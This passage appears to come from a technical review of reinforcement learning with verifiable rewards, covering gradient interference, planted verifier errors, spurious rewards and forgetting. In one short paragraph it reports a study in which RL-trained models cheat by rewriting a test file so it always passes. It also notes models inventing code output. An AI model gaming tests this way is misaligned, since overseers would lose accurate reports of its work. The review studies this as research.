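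Clipping didn't prevent these changes. It limits how far an update can move the probabilities of the sampled responses. The frequency of violations of this limit stayed stable on the training batches but rose steadily on the base model's responses to other prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that larger drops in log-probability coincided with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation is weak evidence of causation because both quantities tend to fall during training, so checkpoints further apart usually show larger drops in both.

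Their remedy, SELF, is a more direct test. It trains only on problems where the model's most probable response fails, and it replaces the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one. At the largest sampling budgets, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 combinations and the base model in nine. It also reduced the measured interference. Because SELF changes both the penalty and which problems are used for training, the comparison with GRPO doesn't show which change helped.

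### Whether the measurements disagree

Two other studies seem to contradict these findings. Chen and colleagues report little gradient interference. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, who trained models on a sequence of tasks, found that the gradients of different tasks mostly point in similar directions. But the studies measured different things:

| Study | Models | Quantity measured | Result |
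|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Logit gradients for two random GSM8K questions | Positive alignment |
| Barakat and colleagues | Two distilled reasoning models, 7B and 8B | One prompt's pass-rate gradient against the average | Mostly positive for easy prompts, negative for hard ones |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, Llama-3.2-3B | Change in log-probability of the base model's correct responses | Increasingly negative |
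| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-3B | Gradients of correct responses to two prompts | High similarity among easy prompts, low for unlearnable ones |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average gradients of two tasks | Mean cosine 0.345 among algorithmic tasks, −0.01 between algorithmic and algebra tasks |

Chen and colleagues studied why a model never gets better at some problems even though it finds correct responses to them during training. They call a problem unlearnable if both the base model and the trained model solve it less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs, and 26% were learnable in all three. Guaranteeing one correct response in every group of eight didn't help, nor did loosening the clipping or removing the KL penalty.

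Their finding of little interference comes from testing whether the gradients from correct and incorrect responses cancel, both within a prompt and across the whole training set. They found no sign that such cancellation explained the unlearnable problems. Nguyen and colleagues asked instead whether updates on some prompts make correct responses to other prompts less likely. This could happen even if the gradients from correct and incorrect responses don't cancel.

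The comparison within a prompt is also hard to interpret. Log-probability gradients average to zero over a policy's responses, so the average over correct responses must point exactly opposite to the average over incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues divide each gradient by response length, so this rule doesn't strictly apply to their data, but the rule still implies that the measured angle depends heavily on response length, sampling noise and whether the gradient includes the sign of the advantage.

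Their other measurement is more relevant because the average gradient over correct responses is $\nabla\mu/\mu$, so comparing it between prompts measures prompt interference directly, apart from the averaging over tokens. Easy problems had very similar gradients, with cosines above 0.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gradients of unlearnable problems had low similarity to those of every group, including other unlearnable problems, so updates on other problems do little for them. But this can't fully explain why they stay unsolved, because training on them alone, with 64 responses each, also failed.

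Luo and colleagues compared whole tasks, such as decoding a Caesar cipher and measuring out water with jugs. Among ten algorithmic tasks, 82% of the pairs had positively aligned gradients, which fits their finding that training on later tasks caused only modest forgetting of earlier ones. But averages over tasks can hide conflicts between prompts. Two tasks that each contain the 60–40 mix of prompts A and B have identical average gradients, yet if we draw one prompt from each task, the two conflict 48% of the time. Alignment also doesn't extend to all reasoning, since the cosine between the gradients of algorithmic and algebra tasks was near zero.

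The falling log-probabilities that Nguyen and colleagues observed can also occur when tasks are positively aligned. Suppose the policy for the five-response prompt changes to (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005). The pass rate rises from 50% to 99%, but the average log-probability of the base model's correct responses falls by 0.85. A step on another prompt that moves this policy in the same direction is positive interference when measured by pass rate but negative interference when measured by log-probability.

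Gradient alignment can also change during training, so good alignment in a base model doesn't guarantee good alignment several hundred steps later. Fan and colleagues took their measurements without any RLVR training, and Chen and colleagues took most of theirs on the initial policy. In the pass@8 experiment, the two gradients were slightly aligned at the start but clearly opposed by the end. The interference in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also grew during training.

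Studies disagree about whether gradients for different problems become more alike during training. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that they do, because updates changed the log-probabilities of outside responses by increasing amounts. Chen and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found them more spread out after 50 steps than at the start. The inference is weaker evidence than the direct measurement, because larger gradients would also produce larger changes without being any more similar.

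The other disagreement is about hard prompts. Barakat and colleagues found that the gradients of hard prompts oppose the average gradient, while Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of unlearnable problems have little in common with any others. The results may differ because of the models, because of the choice of weights for the gradients, or because only some hard problems are unlearnable. Both results imply that training on easy prompts does little to help with the hardest ones, but only Barakat and colleagues' result implies that it makes performance on them worse.

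## A controlled comparison of shared and separate networks

A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute its success-conditioned distribution $p^*$ exactly. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues therefore used a task with only 100 responses per prompt, so they could calculate every probability at every training step. They trained the same small network with and without shared weights and measured how far each version moved from exact conditioning.

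### The task and the verifier

The 64 prompts are multiplication problems with both factors between 2 and 9, and a response is any two-digit string from 00 to 99. The network is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 weights. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one planted wrong answer, which is not the correct product for any other prompt.

For each prompt, the verifier accepts one of the 99 wrong answers, so its error rate stays fixed. The experiment varies how many prompts share the same planted answer, from a different one for each prompt to a single one for all 64. Li and colleagues call the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts a given wrong answer that answer's universality, $u$, which here ranges from 1/64 to 1.

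The comparison started with a base model trained on examples that included the planted answers. It was correct 44% of the time on average, doing well on some prompts and badly on others. Averaged over prompts, 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on the planted answer. This average is called the "wrong share".

Li and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps with the Adam optimizer, ten random seeds and no KL penalty. They summed over all 100 responses to get the exact gradient, so the main experiment had no sampling noise. They reported the smallest learning rate whose final pass rate came within 0.001 of the best, a choice that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

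### What exact conditioning predicts

Conditioning on success multiplies the probabilities of a prompt's correct and planted answers by the same factor. The wrong share should therefore stay at 0.128 for every $u$, with or without a finite KL penalty. The policy has departed from $p^*$ if this share changes, and may have departed even if it doesn't, because changes on different prompts can cancel.

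This prediction requires averaging the share over prompts instead of pooling all accepted answers. Suppose an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.9 with 1% of its accepted answers wrong, and a hard prompt has a pass rate of 0.1 with 50% wrong. The pooled share is 5.9%. After exact conditioning, answers to both prompts always pass, and the pooled share rises to 25.5%, although neither prompt's mix of accepted answers has changed. In the multiplication task, exact conditioning would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

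### Shared weights and separate copies

With shared weights, the wrong share fell from 0.128 to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4% when each prompt had its own planted answer. When all prompts had the same planted answer, the wrong share ended at 0.160 on average and accuracy reached 84.0%.

The ten seeds varied widely around the average of 0.160. Nine ended between 0.02 and 0.22, and the other ended at 0.56. The median, 0.11, is below the base model's share. At this learning rate, then, the results show that training suppresses a widely shared wrong answer less, but not that it amplifies one.

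The main control gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, trained only on that prompt. All copies started from the same base weights and trained for the same number of steps. The wrong share rose by 0.002 for each doubling of $u$, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.021 for the shared network. With the same planted answer everywhere, the copies lowered the wrong share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy.

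Compared with the copies, sharing lowered the average log-odds of the planted answer against the correct one by 1.00 at $u=1/64$, the low end of the range, and raised them by 2.11 at $u=1$, the high end.

The copies didn't match $p^*$ either, since their wrong share also fell. Weight sharing is therefore not the only cause of the mismatch, but it explains why the mismatch depends on what the verifier accepts on other prompts.

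### How other prompts move a wrong answer

The advantage of a response is its reward minus the pass rate $\mu$. Training therefore pushes a planted answer $h$ up in proportion to $1-\mu$ on a prompt that accepts it and down in proportion to $\mu$ on a prompt that rejects it. Each push is also proportional to the probability of $h$ on that prompt, because an answer the model never gives there doesn't affect the update.

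With shared weights, these pushes also affect the same answer's probability on other prompts. Suppose the pass rate is 0.5 everywhere, $h$ is equally probable on all 64 prompts, and the prompts affect each other equally. If $h$ passes on 48 prompts, they push it up by a total of $48\times0.5=24$ units, while the other 16 push it down by $16\times0.5=8$, so $h$ gains probability. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the upward total is $48\times0.1=4.8$ and the downward total is $16\times0.9=14.4$, so training can first amplify an answer and later suppress it.

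Li and colleagues derive the general threshold from the earlier drift formula. For the effect on $h$ at prompt $x$, they weight every prompt $x'$ by

$$w_{x'}=K\big((x,h),(x',h)\big)\,\pi(h\mid x'),$$

where $K$ is the tangent kernel. The effective universality is the share of this weight on prompts that accept $h$:

$$u_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sum_{x'\text{ accepts }h}w_{x'}}{\sum_{x'}w_{x'}}.$$

If every prompt has the same pass rate $\mu$, the pushes through equal answers change $\log\pi(h\mid x)$ at the rate

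$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{x'}w_{x'}\Big)\big(u_{\text{eff}}-\mu\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. If the total weight is positive, $h$ rises when $u_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds the pass rate and falls when it doesn't. To gain on the correct answer, $h$ must also outpace the correct answer's own growth. The derivation assumes that correct answers on different prompts don't reinforce each other, and it leaves out the effects of different answers on one another.

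The real model violates some of these assumptions. Its pass rates vary widely between prompts, and 13% of the kernel values between equal answers are negative. During a run with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the predicted push on the planted answer relative to the correct one had the right sign for 93% of the averages over prompts, but only 70% of individual prompts. The omitted effects were typically about as large as the total effect of other prompts. The threshold is therefore a rough guide to direction and does not give the final wrong share.

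A further experiment tested the role of the base model. In the main experiment, the base model had learned each planted answer mostly on the prompts that accept it. At $u=1/4$, these prompts accounted for 68% of the answer's total probability, so the other prompts pushed the answer down only weakly. Li and colleagues then trained a base model to give the same wrong answer on every prompt and varied only which prompts accepted it. With this base model, the accepting prompts accounted for about 25% of the probability at $u=1/4$. The shared network suppressed the answer at every tested value of $u$ below 1, including 1/2, and did so more strongly than a policy with separate parameters.

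Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a growth condition that doesn't require equal pass rates. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log of the total probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the pooled wrong share. Under gradient flow, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when weight changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in wrong answers can lead to further increases. But because $q$ is pooled across prompts, it can grow even when no individual prompt's mix changes.

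### Learning rates, GRPO and the KL penalty

The learning rate strongly affects whether the wrong share ends above or below the base model's. The table gives the average change in the wrong share and omits the two settings where training diverged. The GRPO runs sample eight responses per prompt.

| Method | Learning rate | Change at $u=1/64$ | Change at $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
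| Adam, exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| SGD, exact gradient | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| SGD, exact gradient | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

In every row, the wrong share ends higher when all prompts accept the same answer. This ordering is the study's most reliable result. Whether the share rises or falls during training is less reliable, since large learning rates can amplify even an answer that only one prompt accepts.

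The main experiment's average at $u=1$ is modest partly because of the rule for choosing the learning rate. With Adam, the rates 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 all reached a pass rate of essentially 100%, and the rule gave the smallest. A rate of 0.003 would have raised the final wrong share from about 0.16 to more than 0.7 with no visible change in reward. With SGD and a rate chosen by the same rule, the network ended up giving the planted answer to every prompt, and its accuracy was zero.

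A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward exact conditioning. At $u=1/64$, a penalty of $\beta=0.3$ restored the base model's wrong share but reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Most of this loss comes from exact conditioning itself, since the policy had become more accurate by departing from it. Every answer drawn from the exact distribution $p^*$ passes, but 12.8% are planted wrong answers, so $p^*$ is only about 87% accurate. The tilted distribution at $\beta=0.3$ also keeps some rejected answers, which lowers accuracy further.

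### Why capacity is an unlikely cause

A network might also depart from $p^*$ because it is too small to represent it. Specifying every distribution takes $64\times99=6{,}336$ numbers, and the network has about 16 weights per number. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that a slightly smaller two-layer transformer could store about 387,000 bits of random data, or 61 bits per number. The true capacity may be higher, since Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that transformers memorize more with longer training and better tuning than earlier studies suggested.

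Storage capacity alone doesn't prove that the network can produce every set of 64 distributions. Li and colleagues tried to equalize the probabilities of two kinds of planted answer in a base model. They made the probabilities equal on average but not on every prompt, and concluded that the shared network cannot represent an arbitrary split. Their result could also mean that supervised training failed to find the right weights.

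The reinforcement learning runs give better evidence. With the KL penalty, the shared network kept the base model's average wrong share at $u=1/64$. Without the penalty, the same network at $u=1$ reached policies with wrong shares from about 0.16 to nearly 1, all with almost perfect pass rates. The reward does not distinguish between these policies. The network could represent all of them, so training rather than capacity determined which one it reached.

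### Two repairs that remove equally many errors

If shared errors spread more readily, repairing them should help more. Li and colleagues tested this with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One repair removed the common answer and the other removed all the specific ones. Each eliminated 64 pairs of a prompt and an accepted wrong answer, so the two repairs were equal by a simple count of errors.

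Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the common answer was removed and 90.9% when the specific answers were removed, a difference of 8 points. At three times the learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points, although it varied considerably between seeds.

Sharing doesn't account for all of this difference. With separate parameters for each prompt, the repairs still differed by 6 points, because the base model gave the two kinds of wrong answer different probabilities. If the two effects add, sharing contributed about 32 points at the larger learning rate and about 2 at the smaller one, too little to distinguish from zero.

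The pass rate was at least 97.3% after either repair, so it didn't reveal the difference. Moya and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Relabeling some accepted answers from correct to wrong doesn't change the verifier's rewards, so it doesn't change anything in the training record. Finding such errors takes outside information, such as a person checking a sample of accepted responses.

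### Inherited and amplified errors in language models

Studies of larger models disagree about whether training preserves a base model's wrongly accepted answers or makes them more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors in these studies differ in how many prompts share them, but they haven't tested this on a language model. In their simple setting, a shared error is a single two-digit string that they planted through supervised training, whereas a language model can word the same mistake in many ways.

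The best evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. In the main model, programs that passed these tests but failed a more thorough set made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% at the end. The base models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before this training. Replacing the original tests with the thorough ones improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points.

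These errors were mostly specific to one problem, so based on the multiplication experiment, the share should have declined. It stayed flat instead, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The wrong programs may have been too varied to affect each other. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang's measure also pools programs across problems, and exact conditioning can change a pooled share, so the flat trend is not a precise test of inheritance.

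Random verifier errors also do limited damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all the test results for a prompt's group of responses up to 20% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score stayed within one point of its score when trained without errors, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that random errors mainly slow learning as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In both cases the errors don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

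In the clearest case of amplification, the same trick works on every prompt. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with an editable file containing the test. About 1.2% of the supervised fine-tuning examples cheated, such as by making the test always pass. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by overriding the test. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but almost never cheated, so a trick that works on every prompt isn't always amplified.

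Spreading also doesn't always destroy correct behavior. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", models put it in front of mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off lower than in normal training. When it was "python", models wrote code and invented its output, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Either word could earn reward on every prompt, but only "python" led models to replace correct calculation.

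*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that shared errors matter in language models. For several models, Wilson, Huang and Huang found that when a batch contains 64 or more prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. They then compared the average updates from faulty and correct rewards on the same responses by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After correction for noise, a cosine of 1 between the two updates means they point in the same direction.

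| Faulty rewards | Random errors | Errors that follow a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The shared rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.) Random errors didn't change the direction even when almost a third of the rewards were wrong, but the same number of systematic errors reversed it.

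But errors that share a pattern across prompts don't necessarily cause harm. A learned reward model's errors were at least as similar across prompts as those of the length rule, yet its update had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct update. Errors that point mostly along the correct direction mainly change the size of the step.

These measurements describe single updates, and small differences can add up over a run. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for matching the most common answer among its samples. At the start of training, the average update from these rewards was indistinguishable in direction from the average update from correct rewards. After 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 77.2% of test problems, compared with 84.5% after training with correct rewards.

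## What the compromise does on unseen prompts

Most prompts people give a trained model never appeared in its training. The training objective contains no term for these prompts, so the model's behavior on them depends on how training on other prompts changed the shared weights.

### A prompt outside the objective

In the 60–40 example, prompt A accepts only "1" and prompt B only "2". Suppose a third prompt, C, also accepts only "2" but is left out of training, and the model answers "1" with the same probability $p$ on all three. Training at $\beta=0.1$ raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.88, so the pass rate on C falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. If C accepted only "1", its pass rate would rise to 0.88 instead. The KL penalty doesn't count changes on C, because training computes it only on A and B.

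With a single weight, the fit to A and B also determines the behavior on C, but with more weights it may not. Suppose the log-odds of "1" are $\theta_1$ on A and B and $\theta_1+\theta_2$ on C, and both weights start at zero. The objective doesn't depend on $\theta_2$, so an optimal policy can have any possible pass rate on C. Gradient ascent leaves $\theta_2$ at zero, so the pass rate on C falls to 0.12 as before. If the network instead has one weight for the log-odds on A and B and a separate weight for those on C, it can express the same policies and ends with the same behavior on A and B, but its pass rate on C stays at 0.5. The projection alone therefore doesn't determine the behavior on unseen prompts, which also depends on how the weights produce the policy and on the path that training takes.

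An unseen prompt may have no ideal distribution to compare the model with, because the success-conditioned distribution $p^*$ is defined only for prompts that have a verifier. A new mathematics problem has a verifier in principle, even if nobody has written down the answer, but a request for advice or a poem may not. Without a verifier, the distance from $p^*$ is undefined, though we can still measure how far the model has moved from the base model or ask people which response they prefer.

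### Procedures and answers

Some changes to the policy, such as working step by step, checking a calculation, or putting the final answer where the verifier reads it, help on many prompts. Others, such as making a particular number more likely, help on only one.

A simple model shows why training can favor general changes. Let the log-odds of passing prompt $x$ be $g+s_x$, where all prompts share the weight $g$ and only $x$ uses $s_x$. With $N$ equally frequent prompts at the same pass rate, every prompt pushes $g$ up but only one pushes each $s_x$, so under gradient ascent $g$ grows $N$ times as fast as each $s_x$. Only the increase in $g$ helps a new prompt. Nearly all of the gain in log-odds therefore carries over when there are thousands of training prompts, but only half does when there is one, because the two weights then grow equally.

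In real training, Adam reduces the advantage of $g$ because it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. Prompts can also push shared weights in opposite directions, and pass@$k$ on test problems can fall while accuracy rises, as an earlier section described.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ten algorithmic tasks in sequence and found that it got better at one of them, measuring out water with jugs, before training on that task began. It improved again while training on the tasks that followed. Across five such sequences, including three with visual puzzles, later training lowered performance on earlier tasks by only 2.47 percentage points on average.

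The models still ended at 88% of the performance of joint training on all the tasks. Mixing prompts from earlier tasks back into training raised the average score on the algorithmic sequence from 49.9% to 63.3%, close to joint training's 65.3%. This worked only when the current model wrote new responses to the old prompts. Reusing stored responses gave 47.5%, worse than leaving the old prompts out.

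### Training on a single problem

If prompts share a weight like $g$, training on even one problem should change it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one geometry problem and sampled eight responses to each copy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems raised that average to 35.9%.

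Training on the geometry problem also improved accuracy in other subjects. Accuracy on the number theory problems in MATH500 rose from 24.2% to 83.9%. Training on a single number theory problem raised it to only 66.1%, while training on a single precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. Training on the geometry problem also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%.

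Another training problem shows how little the answer itself may matter. It asks for a wind speed, and its last step is the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.699. The dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The base model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so the verifier rejected most of the accurate answers. Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward:

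| Training on the wind problem | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output and the usual penalties | 65.4% |

Rewarding 12.8 instead of 12.7 made little difference, since the same method leads to both. The model was too unlikely to answer 929725 to earn rewards for it, so that run resembled the one with no reward. The base model sometimes answers 4, and rewarding that answer gave a worse result than rewarding nothing. This fits the distinction between procedures and answers, since the useful part of the training signal came from the working that leads to an answer near 12.7.

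The last row also shows that MATH500 accuracy can rise by 29 points without any reward, so much of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. To check this, Wang and colleagues rewarded every response from which the verifier could extract a final answer, right or wrong. This raised accuracy by about 29 points on MATH500 and about 11 points on average over the six benchmarks. Rewarding the dataset's answer to the wind problem added another 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on average. Correcting the format could therefore account for roughly four fifths of the MATH500 gain and two thirds of the average gain. Wang and colleagues found that it also explained a large part of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems.

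Results for other models, averaged over the six benchmarks, point the same way. "One problem" is the wind problem in every row.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
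| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The Instruct version of the smallest Qwen mathematics model, already trained to follow instructions, starts with almost the same score that the base version reaches after one-problem training, and it gains only 1.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to seven popular papers, including this one. They compared the papers' scores for untrained models with official figures and standardized evaluations, and found that most of the papers had understated those scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. One-problem training is therefore good evidence that a small general change can raise scores on unseen problems, but weaker evidence that it improves reasoning.

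The run on the wind problem also shows that how well a policy fits a training prompt can differ from how well it performs on other prompts. Training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but average test accuracy rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860, the model's responses to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but its test responses remained readable and it scored 74% on MATH500. The policy nearly always passed on its only training prompt, but it was very far from the success-conditioned distribution there because the base model would almost never write such text.

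### Rewards without information

Random rewards are a more extreme test. If a coin toss decides each reward, the reward has zero covariance with the tangent kernel, so the drift formula predicts no change on average on any prompt. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that GRPO with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Similar training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

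"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gain to clipping, which the drift formula leaves out. GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability has grown by a set factor. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 before clipping takes effect, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random updates could therefore favor what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it, and the share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

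Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to be a learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made models more deterministic, but this alone didn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models. They propose that stronger models write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the rewards do less damage. This explains why a strong model might lose less than a weak one, but less clearly why a strong model would gain. They also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

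Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate was zero on a benchmark released after the model, and also on the AIME 2025 competition problems, where *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared.

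Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this interpretation by identifying particular layers in the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall.

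Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of more selected data. Each version wrote a set of responses, and both then trained on both sets with identical random rewards. Accuracy is on new problems, and each row covers 16 runs:

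| Responses written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn rewards can't explain the difference. The best runs can be misleading, however. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, over 90% of the total gain in its row, while the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but picking the best run by its test accuracy uses that information. The 13.7-point average in the last row is stronger evidence because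 no single run accounts for most of it.

Another of their experiments replaced the mathematics problems in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompts still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The successful run had no training problems whose answers it could learn, so it must have changed some more general behavior that the instruction evoked.

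Mao and colleagues' results and Wu and colleagues' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On clean arithmetic, Wu and colleagues found that random rewards made training unstable, and Mao and colleagues found that results varied widely from run to run. The drift formula gives an average, and a single run of noisy updates can move far from it. If the model has a general approach it rarely uses, some of these runs will make the model use it more often and raise accuracy on many unseen prompts.

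### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Training can also damage abilities that it never rewards. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning does less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. They say that many policies solve the new task, and that a model learning from its own samples tends to find one close to the base model.

One study used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts with answers from other sources. Both methods ran with dozens of settings so that they could be compared at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on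 unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Forgetting followed the average of $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\pi)$ over the new task's prompts. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment, which could run to convergence, it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. If the relationship is reliable, measurements on training prompts can predict forgetting on prompts outside the training set.

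The image experiment also tested whether the target matters more than the algorithm. A small network first learned to recognize digits and items of clothing, then trained on digits alone, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the base model's. By the result in the first section, this is the success-conditioned distribution. Supervised training on labels from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. This is good evidence that $p^*$ is a better target for preserving other abilities than an arbitrary set of correct answers.

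To find out why reinforcement learning stays closer, they compared four methods on chemistry. A method that learned only from the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO. Another that learned from both good and bad responses from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the model's own policy therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes, the cause Lai and colleagues had proposed.

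The theory behind the claim is weaker than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, if the policy family is convex and some regularity conditions hold, policy gradients converge to the policy closest to the base model among those that always pass. A network's policy family usually isn't convex. Their suggested example, an exponential family, usually isn't either, because a mixture of two members typically falls outside it. Their proof also treats training as a series of complete projections, but ordinary gradient steps can lead to a different policy.

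The five-response prompt from the first section shows the difference. If each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate from the base model, the second response holds about 79% of the accepted probability when the pass rate reaches 99%, compared with 44% under $p^*$. The KL divergence from the base model is then about 0.91, whereas a policy with the same pass rate and the right proportions would have a divergence of only 0.64. Always giving the first response would result in a divergence of 2.30. Gradient training ends fairly close to the base model, but not at the closest policy with that pass rate, even though the policy family contains it.

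The link between divergence and forgetting can't be a general law either. In the example with prompt C, two networks made identical changes on A and B, so they diverged equally on the training prompts, yet one lost most of its ability on C and the other lost none. The observed curves must therefore depend on regularities in how real networks share weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why larger divergence causes more forgetting. They also did not test larger models.

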